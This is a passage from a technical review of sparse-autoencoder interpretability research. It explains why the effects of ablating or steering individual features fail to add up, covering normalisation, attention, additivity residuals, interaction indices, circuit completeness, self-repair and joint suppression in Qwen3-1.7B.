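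Ablating the first feature lowers its own readout from 0.6 to 0 and raises the second feature's from 0.8 to 1. The first feature's target share is therefore 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, compared with 1 when it is active alone. The second readout rises even though the two directions don't overlap, because removing the first feature's contribution leaves a shorter activation, which the network then scales up.

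Each of these side effects shrinks when more features are active, but their total may not. Suppose 80 features contribute vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Ablating one raises each of the other 79 readouts by only 0.6%, but these changes add up to half the change in the target, so the target share is about 0.67. An experimenter who checked only a few of the other readouts would find almost no side effects.

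The most common forms of normalisation are LayerNorm and a variant called RMSNorm. LayerNorm is

LayerNorm(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation's entries, and γ and β are learned constants for each entry. RMSNorm omits the subtraction of the mean. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so the interaction comes from dividing by σ, which depends on everything in the activation. Apart from a constant factor and a tiny term that prevents division by zero, this is the same as dividing by length.

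In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how this division affects attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final activation, recalculated σ and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token, which is the head's direct effect. A common approximation keeps the old value of σ instead. Across 1,000 passages, it was off by an average of 49% of the typical direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

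The example with lengths 3 and 4 shows how such an error arises. Suppose a logit is the sum of the two rescaled contributions. Ablating the first feature lowers the logit from 1.4 to 1.0, a drop of 0.4. With the old scale, the predicted drop is 0.6, because the calculation leaves out the increase in the second contribution. But the 49% figure applies to attention heads, and a single SAE feature usually makes up a much smaller part of the activation.

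Baroni and colleagues also removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ with a constant in one place at a time and continued training after each replacement. On text that resembled the models' training data, the loss was about 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. The approximation became exact for direct effects on the logits, since nothing nonlinear remained between the final activation and the logits. Attribution patching, which linearly estimates the effects of changing earlier activations, did not become significantly more accurate. This suggests that attention and the MLPs contribute more to its error than LayerNorm does.

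### Attention and gates

Each attention head uses a softmax to divide a fixed total of attention among the current token and those before it. The head calculates a score for each token, raises e to the power of that score, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all the tokens. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a feature then adds 1.1 to the first token's score, which triples e to the power of that score. The first token now receives 0.75 of the attention. Ablating the feature lowers this to 0.50, a drop of 0.25.

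Other features can make the same ablation matter much less. If one of them multiplies the second token's term in the sum by 27, the ablation lowers the first token's attention from 0.10 to 0.04. If one instead multiplies the first token's term by 9, the ablation lowers that attention from 0.96 to 0.90. The feature under test adds 1.1 to the score in all three cases, but its effect on attention is only about a quarter as large when either token already dominates.

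Reducing attention to one token also increases attention to the rest. Turner and colleagues derive the size of this side effect. If a token receives a share A of the attention and an experimenter removes a contribution c from its score, the shares of all the other tokens are divided by

r = 1 − A(1 − e^(−c))

In the first case, A is 0.75 and r is 0.5, so the second token's share doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. This affects the output only if the head would copy different vectors from the two tokens.

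Attention scores depend on pairs of features. A head calculates each score by multiplying values derived from the current token's activation by values derived from another token's. A feature at the current token may therefore have no effect on a score unless a matching feature is active at the other token.

Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use a similar multiplication in their MLPs. Each unit multiplies one value derived from the activation by another that acts as a gate. If one feature sets the first value to 2 and a second feature sets the gate to 3, the unit outputs 6. Ablating either feature, or both, reduces the output to 0. If the second feature is absent and the gate is at zero, ablating the first has no effect on the unit's output.

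A threshold can also make the effect of one input depend on the others. In their one-layer transformer, Turner and colleagues traced a feature that fires on line breaks, mostly in computer code. Attention supplies about as much input to this feature at certain other whitespace tokens, but the feature mostly stays off there because those tokens themselves contribute a large negative input. Removing the input from attention would therefore switch the feature off at a line break but usually do nothing at the other tokens, where it is already off.

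Removing a negative contribution to an inactive feature could switch it on. A linear approximation that treats inactive features as fixed at zero would miss this, so Turner and colleagues recalculated whether the feature would pass its threshold.

The same feature receives two inputs that depend on the token's position in the text, one directly and one through attention. These inputs nearly cancel. Across the positions the researchers checked, when one input rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99. Removing either input alone could shift the feature far from its usual behaviour, even though together they contribute little more than a constant.

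### Components that stay silent in isolation

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its decoder directions match known feature directions. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether a good match also means that the SAE's entry for a feature has the expected causal effect. This July 2026 preprint by an independent researcher has not been peer reviewed.

Bal trained a toy model to compress 32 features, each active 5% of the time, into 8 dimensions. The model represented only 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 entries, called components here to distinguish them from the toy model's features. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the component with the closest decoder direction, ignoring its sign, and ran 500 inputs on which only that feature was active.

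In the best SAE, which kept 4 components active at a time, 2 of the 22 matched components never fired on these inputs. In a deliberately weak SAE, which kept 13 active, 17 of the 22 never fired. Ablating these components had a measured effect of exactly zero because they were already at zero.

The larger number is less striking than it sounds because only one of the 17 silent components passed the standard test for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The other 16 were poor matches to begin with. Bal's abstract nevertheless describes the number as up to 77% of the features that pass this test.

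Bal later retrained both SAEs with a procedure that is deterministic on a given system. The best SAE again had 2 silent components among 22 good matches, while the weak one had 3 among 18. In the earlier runs, only about one feature in nine had a good match in the weak SAE, so retraining changed that SAE a great deal. The figure of 17 is not a stable estimate of how often such failures occur.

The two failures in the best SAE are more informative, because the matches were almost perfect. One involved features 1 and 8 of the toy model, which have nearly opposite directions. The SAE learned a single component for both, pointing along feature 1. Its encoder sets negative values to zero, so the component always fired when feature 1 was active alone and never fired when feature 8 was active alone. The other failure had the same cause. In five such pairs, Bal could still steer the feature that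 didn't activate the shared component by reversing the sign of the edit to that component.

Bal attributes other failures to competition among components. These SAEs keep only the highest-scoring components, so a component can have the right direction and still stay at zero because others score higher.

A component that stays silent when its matched feature is active alone may still fire when other features are active too. In this toy model, if features switch on independently, at least one of the other 21 represented features is active on about two-thirds of the inputs where a given feature is active. Bal's test did not cover those cases. Suppose a feature alone gives its matched component a score of 0.4, but the component needs 0.5 to be among those the SAE keeps. If a second feature adds 0.2 to that score and leaves the other components' scores unchanged, the component will fire. Additional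 features can also raise the other components' scores and so silence a component that fires when its feature is active alone.

If a component fires while a feature is active alongside others, that is also not enough to confirm that the component matches the feature. If feature 1 is active at 0.9 and feature 8 at 0.4, their opposing contributions leave about 0.5 in the direction of feature 1, and the shared component fires even though feature 8 reduces its activity.

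The components that did fire may also look more specific in this test than they would in ordinary use. In the best SAE of the original run, ablating the matched component typically moved the intended output 169 times as far as it moved the other 31 outputs on average, which corresponds to a target share of about 0.84. But the ReLU on the toy model's outputs can hide negative overlap when only one feature is active, as it does for the three features in a plane.

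Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using prompts written to express 83 concepts. These prompts activate many features at once, so a component that never fires on them is also inactive when other features are active, at least in the combinations these prompts produce. Only 7 of the concepts had a good match, and 1 of the 7 matched components never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

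## Whether single-feature effects add up

In the toy networks, features changed one another's effects through overlap, thresholds, rescaling and attention. Researchers can test how much this matters in a trained language model by removing features separately and together and comparing the results.

### Pairwise interaction

Suppose an experimenter keeps or removes two features, A and B, and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Write g(AB) for the readout with both features kept, g(A) and g(B) for the readout with only one kept, and g(none) for the readout with neither. The pairwise interaction is

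g(AB) − g(A) − g(B) + g(none)

The interaction between two features, A and B, is the effect on the readout of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. It is therefore the error in estimating the joint effect by adding the two single-feature effects. It is zero when A changes the readout by the same amount whether or not B is present.

In an AND response, for example, the readout is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Ablating either feature from the full pair lowers the readout by 1. Ablating both also lowers it by 1, although the single-feature effects sum to 2.

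The interaction between two features can depend on which other features are active. Suppose again that a unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and that each feature adds 0.8 to the input. If A and B are the only features, the unit outputs 0.6 with both and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 0.6. If a third feature stays on throughout, the unit outputs 0 with neither A nor B, 0.6 with one of them and 1.4 with both, so the interaction is 0.2. If two other features stay on, the input exceeds 1 even without A and B, so the interaction is 0.

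Researchers give each pair a single score by averaging its interaction over backgrounds. Several such averages, called interaction indices, come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who produce it jointly. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every background equally. If the unit has three features in all, each pair scores 0.4, the mean of 0.6 and 0.2. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) instead puts the features in a random order and uses those that come before both members of a pair as the background. The third feature comes before the other two in a third of all orders, so each pair scores 0.47.

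The three Shapley–Taylor scores add up to 1.4, the unit's output with all three features on. The corresponding Banzhaf scores, 0.4 for each pair and 0.5 for each single feature, add up to 2.7. *Faith-Shap* (2022) argues that the Shapley–Taylor index reaches the right total by giving too much credit to the largest groups it considers. Here the index gives single features no credit, because none can push the unit past its threshold alone. The paper proposes jointly choosing the scores for single features and pairs so that they predict the readout for all subsets as closely as possible.

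### The SAE Additivity Residual

Ma and colleagues measure something broader than the interaction of one pair. They ask how well any sum of single-feature effects could predict the readout. For each prompt, they remove many different subsets of the active features and record the readout each time. They then fit a constant and one effect per feature to these readouts. The SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR, is the share of the variance that remains:

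SAR₁ = mean squared error of the best additive fit / variance of the readout

SAR₂ is the same share after the researchers add a term for every pair.

When all four subsets are equally likely, the AND response has a mean readout of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. The best additive fit is −1/4 plus 1/2 for each feature kept.

| Features kept | Readout | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
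| A | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| B | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| A and B | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Each error is 1/4 in size, so the mean squared error is 1/16. This is the part of the variance that comes from the interaction. SAR₁ is therefore (1/16) / (3/16), or 1/3.

An additive fit can thus explain two-thirds of the variance even when neither feature does anything without the other, so a score of 1/3 is high. An OR response, in which either feature is enough, also scores 1/3, because squaring discards the sign of the interaction. A response scores 1 only when neither feature has any effect on average, as with "exactly one of the two".

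The score also depends on the probability p that the experimenter keeps each feature. The AND response has a SAR₁ of (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 1/3 when p is 0.5 and 1/7 when p is 0.75. Ma and colleagues use 0.5 in their main experiments.

SAR₁ sets a lower limit on the error of any additive prediction, but sums of ordinary ablation effects may have much larger errors, so a low SAR₁ does not guarantee that those effects add up. In the AND example, the best fit gives each feature an effect of 1/2, its average over backgrounds with and without the other feature. An ordinary ablation removes one feature from the full set and measures an effect of 1. Adding two such effects predicts a readout of −1 when both features are gone. The mean squared error over the four subsets is then 1/4, which is four times that of the best fit and greater than the readout's variance.

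If the rest of the network is affine with weights w, removing feature j changes the readout by −w · zⱼdⱼ regardless of which other features are present, so SAR₁ is zero. A nonlinear network can also score zero if it behaves this way over the activations tested. To check the method, Ma and colleagues applied it to linear readouts of the edited activation. The largest median residual was about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error.

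### Ablating features in language models

Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments on three open models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, editing each at a single layer about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token and sampled 384 subsets of them, keeping each feature with probability one half. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. They fitted the effects on 256 subsets and tested the predictions on the other 128.

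They measured six behaviours: copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun in a biography, recalling a fact, naming the indirect object in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and comparing two numbers. The readout was a difference between logits, except for factual recall, which used the logit of one token. The table gives the median estimate of SAR₁ over 1,000 prompts.

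| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Pronoun choice | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Factual recall | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Indirect object | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Number comparison | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Ma and colleagues tested 57 settings, including other layers and four smaller models, and found a positive median residual in every one. But many residuals were small. In the settings in the table, an additive fit typically explained between 92% and 98.5% of the variance.

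Ma and colleagues tested whether any way of dividing up the activation would have done as well. They replaced the 16 feature contributions on each prompt with 16 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves both the subspace and the total contribution. The edited activations therefore keep the same mean and the same spread in every direction, so the mixtures do not lead to larger edits overall.

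The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the medians were 0.0218 for the features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. For number comparison in the same model they were almost equal, at 0.0646 and 0.0656. (This comparison used 100 prompts per setting, so the figures differ slightly from those in the table.)

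The advantage over random mixtures is good evidence that the features reflect something about how later layers process the activation, but it does not show that training the whole dictionary was necessary. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries would be a harder comparison, because the mixtures here break up features that a trained SAE had already selected. Removing whole features may also leave an activation closer to those the network normally processes, and later layers may respond more regularly to these.

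Ma and colleagues also checked whether the fits ranked feature subsets correctly by readout. They call the rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts rank fidelity. It averaged 0.9782 for additive fits and 0.9959 once they added pair terms, and it rose in all 18 settings. The improvement wasn't only due to the fit having more terms, since predictions were worse in every setting when they replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen terms for groups of three.

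A high rank correlation can hide errors that matter to someone choosing an edit. For about 9% of held-out subsets, averaged over the 18 settings, the additive fits were wrong about whether removing the subset would raise or lower the readout. Adding pair terms reduced this to about 5%.

At the earliest layers tested in the three main models (8 or 9), the median residuals ranged from 0.11 to 0.32. The highest, for number comparison in Llama, was close to the value for an AND response. In eight of nine comparisons, the residual was lower at the last layer tested than at the first. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.26 at layer 27. Random mixtures also showed a decrease in eight of the nine comparisons, so part of the decrease comes from having fewer nonlinear layers left after the edit.

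The residual also grew with the number of features tested. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, it was 0.046 with 6 features and 0.087 with 20. The SAEs described earlier often have 80 or more active features, and we cannot tell from these results whether the residual would level off or keep growing.

The sampled subsets also differ from those used in ordinary ablations, which compare the full set with sets that lack one feature. Those are only 17 of the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 features. When each feature has a one-half chance of being kept, 92% of sampled subsets contain between 5 and 11 features. A good fit to these heavily edited activations therefore doesn't establish how accurate a single ordinary ablation is. Smaller edits were more additive, however. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

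These results are encouraging for a researcher who wants to find the features that matter most to one behaviour at a late layer. The researcher can usually rank combinations of features well from a list of their separate effects, if they estimate each effect over varied backgrounds. The results give less support to claims about a feature's exact effect based on a single ablation, particularly at an early layer.

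Better reconstruction would not necessarily make effects more additive. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. Prompts with a larger SAR₁ tended to have more mistakes about the direction of an effect, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to these mistakes.

### Combining steering directions

Additive predictions did much worse when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B with several features at once. They took 16 features that another group had published for steering, each at a different layer between 12 and 30 and each with a fixed strength. They tested 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations, measuring the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects.

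The additive fit left an estimated 0.6424 of the variance unexplained, and its rank fidelity was only 0.5874. Adding pair terms reduced the unexplained share to 0.3891 and raised rank fidelity to 0.7790. Someone who chose a combination by summing the features' separate effects could easily have missed a better one.

The pair terms made the ranking worse in four of the 14 subjects, each of which had only 100 questions. In law they lowered rank fidelity from 0.51 to 0.42, though in chemistry they raised it from 0.32 to 0.71. The size of the residual is also uncertain, because the estimate includes the error from fitting effects to a limited sample. Ma and colleagues obtained 0.78 when they used 384 combinations of the same 16 features instead of 1,024.

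Several differences from the ablation experiments could explain the larger residual. An edit at layer 30 acts on an activation that up to 15 earlier edits have already changed, whereas the ablations were all at one layer. Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. Accuracy, like a RAVEL score, changes only when an edit flips an answer, so two features with perfectly additive effects on the logits can still produce an AND response. Ma and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

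Readouts based on probabilities can also create interactions, because equal changes in a logit do not produce equal changes in probability. One such readout is cross-entropy, the usual measure of a language model's prediction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split each feature's contribution into a part along the main direction in which activations vary and a part perpendicular to it, then ablated each part separately. For 50 features in Pythia-70M, ablating the whole contributions one feature at a time raised cross-entropy by a total of 1.86 nats (a unit of information). Ablating only the perpendicular parts raised it by 1.96 nats, and ablating only the parts along the main direction raised it by 0.03. The separate effects sum to 1.99 nats rather than 1.86, so effects can fail to add up even within a single feature's contribution. Experimenters who report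 an interaction need to say which readout they used.

### Additive effects can still be unspecific

Causal specificity depends on a comparison between readouts, but SAR describes only one readout at a time, so a low or high SAR₁ doesn't show whether a feature is specific.

Overlapping steering vectors show how effects can be additive but unspecific. At one layer of a model, *ORBIT* (2026) found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, and of 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If an experimenter adds the concise and expert vectors at equal length, each direction has only 55% of the intended strength. With the casual and empathetic vectors, each has 146%. The vectors interfere with each other, but SAR₁ would be zero for readouts that only measure the activation along these directions.

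A feature's specificity can also depend on which other features are active, even when their effects on the target readout add up. For example, features A and B might each add 2 to the target readout, while a side readout changes only when both are active.

| Features kept | Target | Side readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 1 |

SAR₁ is 0 for the target and 1/3 for the side readout. Ablating A always lowers the target by 2. If B is absent, nothing else changes and A's target share is 1. If B is present, the side readout also falls by 1 and A's target share is 2/3. An experimenter who calculated SAR only for the target would miss B's effect on A's specificity.

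Running the subset test on target and non-target readouts would reveal cases like this. For each subset, the experimenter would record several readouts and fit each one separately. Comparing subsets with and without a given feature would then give that feature's target share in many backgrounds and show whether the share falls as more features are present. Some readouts would need no extra runs, because each run already produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Checking how an edit to a city's country affects the model's answer about the language spoken there would need more runs, because it requires a different prompt.

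The experimenter would also need to report how much each readout varies, because SAR₁ is a proportion. If the side readout in the table rose by only 0.01 instead of 1, its SAR₁ would still be 1/3, but A's target share would never fall below 0.995. Ma and colleagues report SAR for one readout per behaviour, so their results don't show how often specificity changes in this way.

### The cost of testing combinations

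Running every subset of 16 features on 1,000 prompts would take 65.5 million model runs for each behaviour. Ma and colleagues reduced this to 384,000 by sampling 384 subsets per prompt. Sampling works because a low-order model has few quantities to estimate. An additive model of 16 features has 17, including the constant, and adding all pairs brings the total to 137.

Experimenters can reduce the number of subsets only so far. When Ma and colleagues fitted the pair model to 160 subsets, it ranked held-out combinations better than the additive model in only 9 of 18 settings. With 224 subsets, it did better in all 18. Eighty active features form 3,160 pairs, so at the ratio of subsets to coefficients used in the main experiments, each prompt would need about 6,000 runs. Including groups of three would add another 82,160 terms.

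More detailed accounts of joint effects are even harder to scale. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, separates the influence a variable has alone, the influence variables share, and the influence they have only in combination. This requires 4 terms for two variables, 18 for three and 166 for four.

If only a few interactions are large, an experimenter can search for them without testing every group of features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a search to explain how the words or sentences in a prompt affect a model's output. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from their combination.

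SPEX treats each part of a prompt as an on–off switch. Any response to a set of switches can be written as a sum of terms, one for each group of switches. SPEX finds the groups with large terms by hiding parts of the prompt in patterns taken from an error-correcting code and decoding the changes in the output, much as a decoder finds flipped bits in a garbled message. Kang and colleagues used it on inputs with up to about 1,000 parts, while earlier interaction methods could handle about 20.

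This still takes many model runs for a single prompt. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that finding interactions among up to five of 100 inputs takes about 20,000 runs, far fewer than the 79 million possible groups of that size. It reduces the number of runs about tenfold by using a regularity in the interactions. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when a group of inputs had one of the largest interaction terms, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member did too. Because decision trees build large interactions out of smaller ones, ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and computes the interactions from the trees.

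Decision trees are likely to miss a large interaction whose smaller parts have no effect, as in the "exactly one of the two" response. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method performs worse when interactions lack the nested structure.

They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1 8B, removing sets of heads and measuring accuracy on history questions. Accuracy stayed higher when they took interactions into account in choosing which heads to remove than when they used each head's separate effect. Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, whereas Ma and colleagues' residuals mostly fell with depth. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because removing whole heads is a larger edit than removing SAE features, and accuracy is a less linear readout than a difference between logits. Neither SPEX paper tests SAE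 features, so it is unclear whether interactions between those features are sparse and nested enough for these searches to work.

### Dictionaries with interaction terms

Some researchers build interactions between features into the dictionary itself. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B together with a second module that combines the SAE's features by both addition and multiplication. The reconstruction error was 41% lower than an ordinary SAE's, but most of the benefit came from addition. Claflin also measured how much each version's reconstruction changed the model's predictions. The additive part alone reduced this change by 50.9% and the multiplicative part alone by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the additive part alone.

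Claflin then took one component learned from the multiplicative part and clamped it at several values. Its effects on the logits of formal and emotional words were not additive (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because Claflin had picked the component out of 7,500 for its strong response to formality and emotion.

PolySAE keeps the ordinary SAE encoder but adds interactions to the decoder. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the word "Starbucks" to explain why this might help. An ordinary SAE can give the company its own feature, which hides the connection to "star" and "coffee", or it can activate those two features, which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions a star and some coffee. PolySAE can activate "star" and "coffee" and add a further vector for the combination:

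x = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖqᵢⱼₖ + ε

Here pᵢⱼ is a vector for a pair of features and qᵢⱼₖ is a vector for a triple. The sums run over pairs and triples, and each extra term is zero unless all its features are active. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE builds the pair vectors from a small set of shared directions, about 64 in practice, and does the same for the triples. For GPT-2 Small, this increases the parameter count by about 3%.

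Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four models of up to 2 billion parameters, with three SAE designs for each. PolySAE reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs did. When they used a single feature to classify texts by topic, language or sentiment, PolySAE raised the average F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about 8%. The gain varied widely. With one design, the score rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 Small but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma-2-2B, where it fell on two of the six tasks.

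The strength of a pair's interaction term was barely correlated with how often the two features were active together (0.06), so the terms do not simply reflect co-occurrence. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs for how well the combination matched the meanings of its two features, and about 12% scored above 0.9. That figure would be easier to judge alongside the rate for randomly paired features.

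In the paper's causal test, Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small toward each of 27 combined concepts by adding the decoder directions of the two component features, dᵢ + dⱼ, without the pair vector pᵢⱼ. For example, steering with "Canada" and "oil" led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions moved the intended word closer to the top of the model's predictions in 71% of 324 cases, and they outperformed an ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts. This suggests that training with interactions produces better single-feature directions, but the test did not measure the effect of the pair vectors themselves.

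PolySAE also differs from SAR in the interactions it describes. Its extra terms describe how features combine in an activation that earlier layers have already produced, while SAR measures what later layers do with that activation. Strong pair terms might still help narrow the search for downstream interactions. Of the 50 million pairs Koromilas and colleagues considered, only 292,361 had a term of noticeable strength, and an experimenter could start by ablating both features in each of those pairs together.

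Such an experiment would need a new definition of ablation. Setting "star" to zero in a PolySAE removes zⱼdⱼ and the feature's pair terms with every other active feature, so the edit would be different in a text about coffee, where different features are active.

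## Features that matter only as a group

Some behaviours survive the removal of any one feature but fail when researchers remove several together. Ablating features one at a time cannot detect this, because each feature looks unimportant while the others are still active. A feature can also seem to have no effect when researchers activate it alone, because it works only in combination with another.

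### Removing one feature or adding one

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare three rules for combining two inputs. In their toy network, A and B each supply 1 to a unit when present. Under the AND rule, the unit outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 1. Under the OR rule, it outputs the total, up to a maximum of 1. Under the additive rule, B supplies 1.5 instead of 1, and the unit outputs the whole total. The last two columns show what an experimenter would measure by removing A while B is present, and by adding A while B is absent.

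| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Drop on removing A from both | Rise on adding A to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

Removing features one at a time identifies both partners in an AND response but neither in an OR response, where either one is enough. Adding features one at a time gives the opposite results, so an experimenter who runs both tests can tell the three rules apart. For 16 features this takes only 34 runs, including the full and empty sets.

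Removing or adding features one at a time can miss features that matter only as a group. If a behaviour needs any two of three features, removing one from the full set doesn't stop it, and adding one to an empty set doesn't produce it. All three features therefore score zero on both tests, although the behaviour depends entirely on them. An experimenter would have to change two at once to detect this.

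In a language model, the "empty" set usually comes from a second prompt. Chen and colleagues studied connections between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, not SAE features. In one task, which used the sentence about Mary and John, the second prompt changed the repeated "John" to "Alice" so that the sentence no longer pointed to Mary. To test removal, they ran the original prompt but gave one connection its value from the second prompt. To test addition, they ran the second prompt but gave one connection its value from the original.

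Most automated searches for circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a task) rely on removal. When either of two connections is enough to produce a response (an OR response), a search that deletes connections one after another discards the first it tests, because nothing changes, and keeps the second, which now has no backup. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the search. A method that estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place finds neither. Relying on removal alone makes results unstable. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly ran one search method on the Mary-and-John task, keeping 1,000 connections each time, pairs of circuits found by removal alone differed on about 90 more connections than pairs found with both tests.

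They then classed connections found only by removal tests as AND, those found only by addition tests as OR, and those found by both as additive. As a check, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For AND connections, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR connections, removing one changed little, and for additive connections, removing two changed much more than removing one. The OR result is partly built in, because the researchers put connections in that group only if removal tests had not found them. If one test keeps many more connections than the other, additive connections also end up in the wrong group.

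The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of backups. AND connections usually came from components with different functions. For example, induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, needed input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that pass on the previous token. Additive connections contributed most to the output, which fits the small additivity residuals that Ma and colleagues found for SAE features at late layers.

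### Self-repair

In an OR response, the backup is active all along. Language models can also compensate when later components change their output because an earlier one is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when a single attention layer was ablated, another layer made up for the loss. It also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. If such a layer lowers the score less when the token's lead is smaller, it will partly undo the effect of an ablation. Compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

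*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads. Suppose a head's direct effect on a logit is 2.0, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 1.2. The rest of the network has made up the other 0.8. In Pythia-1B, many heads in later layers showed this self-repair on 1 million tokens of the model's training text, though it was imperfect. Normalisation can produce some of it without any backup, as in the earlier example with contributions of length 3 and 4.

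A single ablation therefore measures what is lost after the network has compensated. A small effect may mean that the feature does little, or that it does a lot but later layers can replace it. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by comparing the direct effect with the total effect, or by also ablating the suspected backups. The self-repair experiments removed whole attention layers or heads, so they do not show how strongly models compensate for the loss of one SAE feature.

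### Suppressing three features in Qwen

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports the most detailed test of joint necessity among SAE features. Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering that feature alone at one strength. A steering grid extends this check by varying the strength, steering several features together and steering along random directions. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model, with an SAE at layer 20.

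When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model open-ended questions, such as what fascinated it, its answers used a narrow vocabulary. At least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "reality", appeared in 82% of its answers to 20 such prompts, but in only 0.3% of its answers to 20 practical ones. They ranked features by how much more active each was on answers that used this vocabulary and chose three high-ranking ones, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer (as in "I don't have personal thoughts") and wonder at the cosmos. The features' directions were nearly at right angles, with pairwise cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24.

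To suppress a feature, they subtracted 500 times its unit-length direction from the activation at every token of the prompt and the answer. They used six prompts, three introspective and three practical, and collected 12 answers to each. The practical prompts asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of how a car engine works and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

Suppressing any one of the three features left the practical answers intact. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three, some recipes kept their layout but were filled with invented words and codes such as "Vc. 100+". Some tyre instructions contained strings of codes such as "(CCL)", and the engine explanations repeated "high-pressure". The researchers concluded that the features can substitute for one another, but the model needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content.

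Suppressing two of the three features gave less clear results. Most recipes and tyre instructions stayed readable, but the engine explanation broke every time. The engine explanation may need two of the three features, but a simpler possibility is that the edit was too large. Suppressing a pair moves the activation by 700 to 790, compared with 500 for one feature, and suppressing any one of the three at a strength of 1,000 also broke the engine explanation. The evidence for joint necessity therefore comes from the recipes and tyre instructions.

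### A group effect or a larger push

An obvious objection to the whole experiment is that any push as large as joint suppression might have emptied the recipes. The three directions add up to a vector of length 1.91, so suppressing them together at 500 moves the activation by about 955, almost twice as far as suppressing one feature at 500.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen answered this objection by comparing edits that distort the activation equally. They suppressed the philosophy feature alone at a strength of 1,000 and did the same with 50 random directions. All three kinds of edit left the activation 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as before, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original. A detector then flagged answers with at least two capitalised codes in brackets, or a code of the "Vc. 100+" type.

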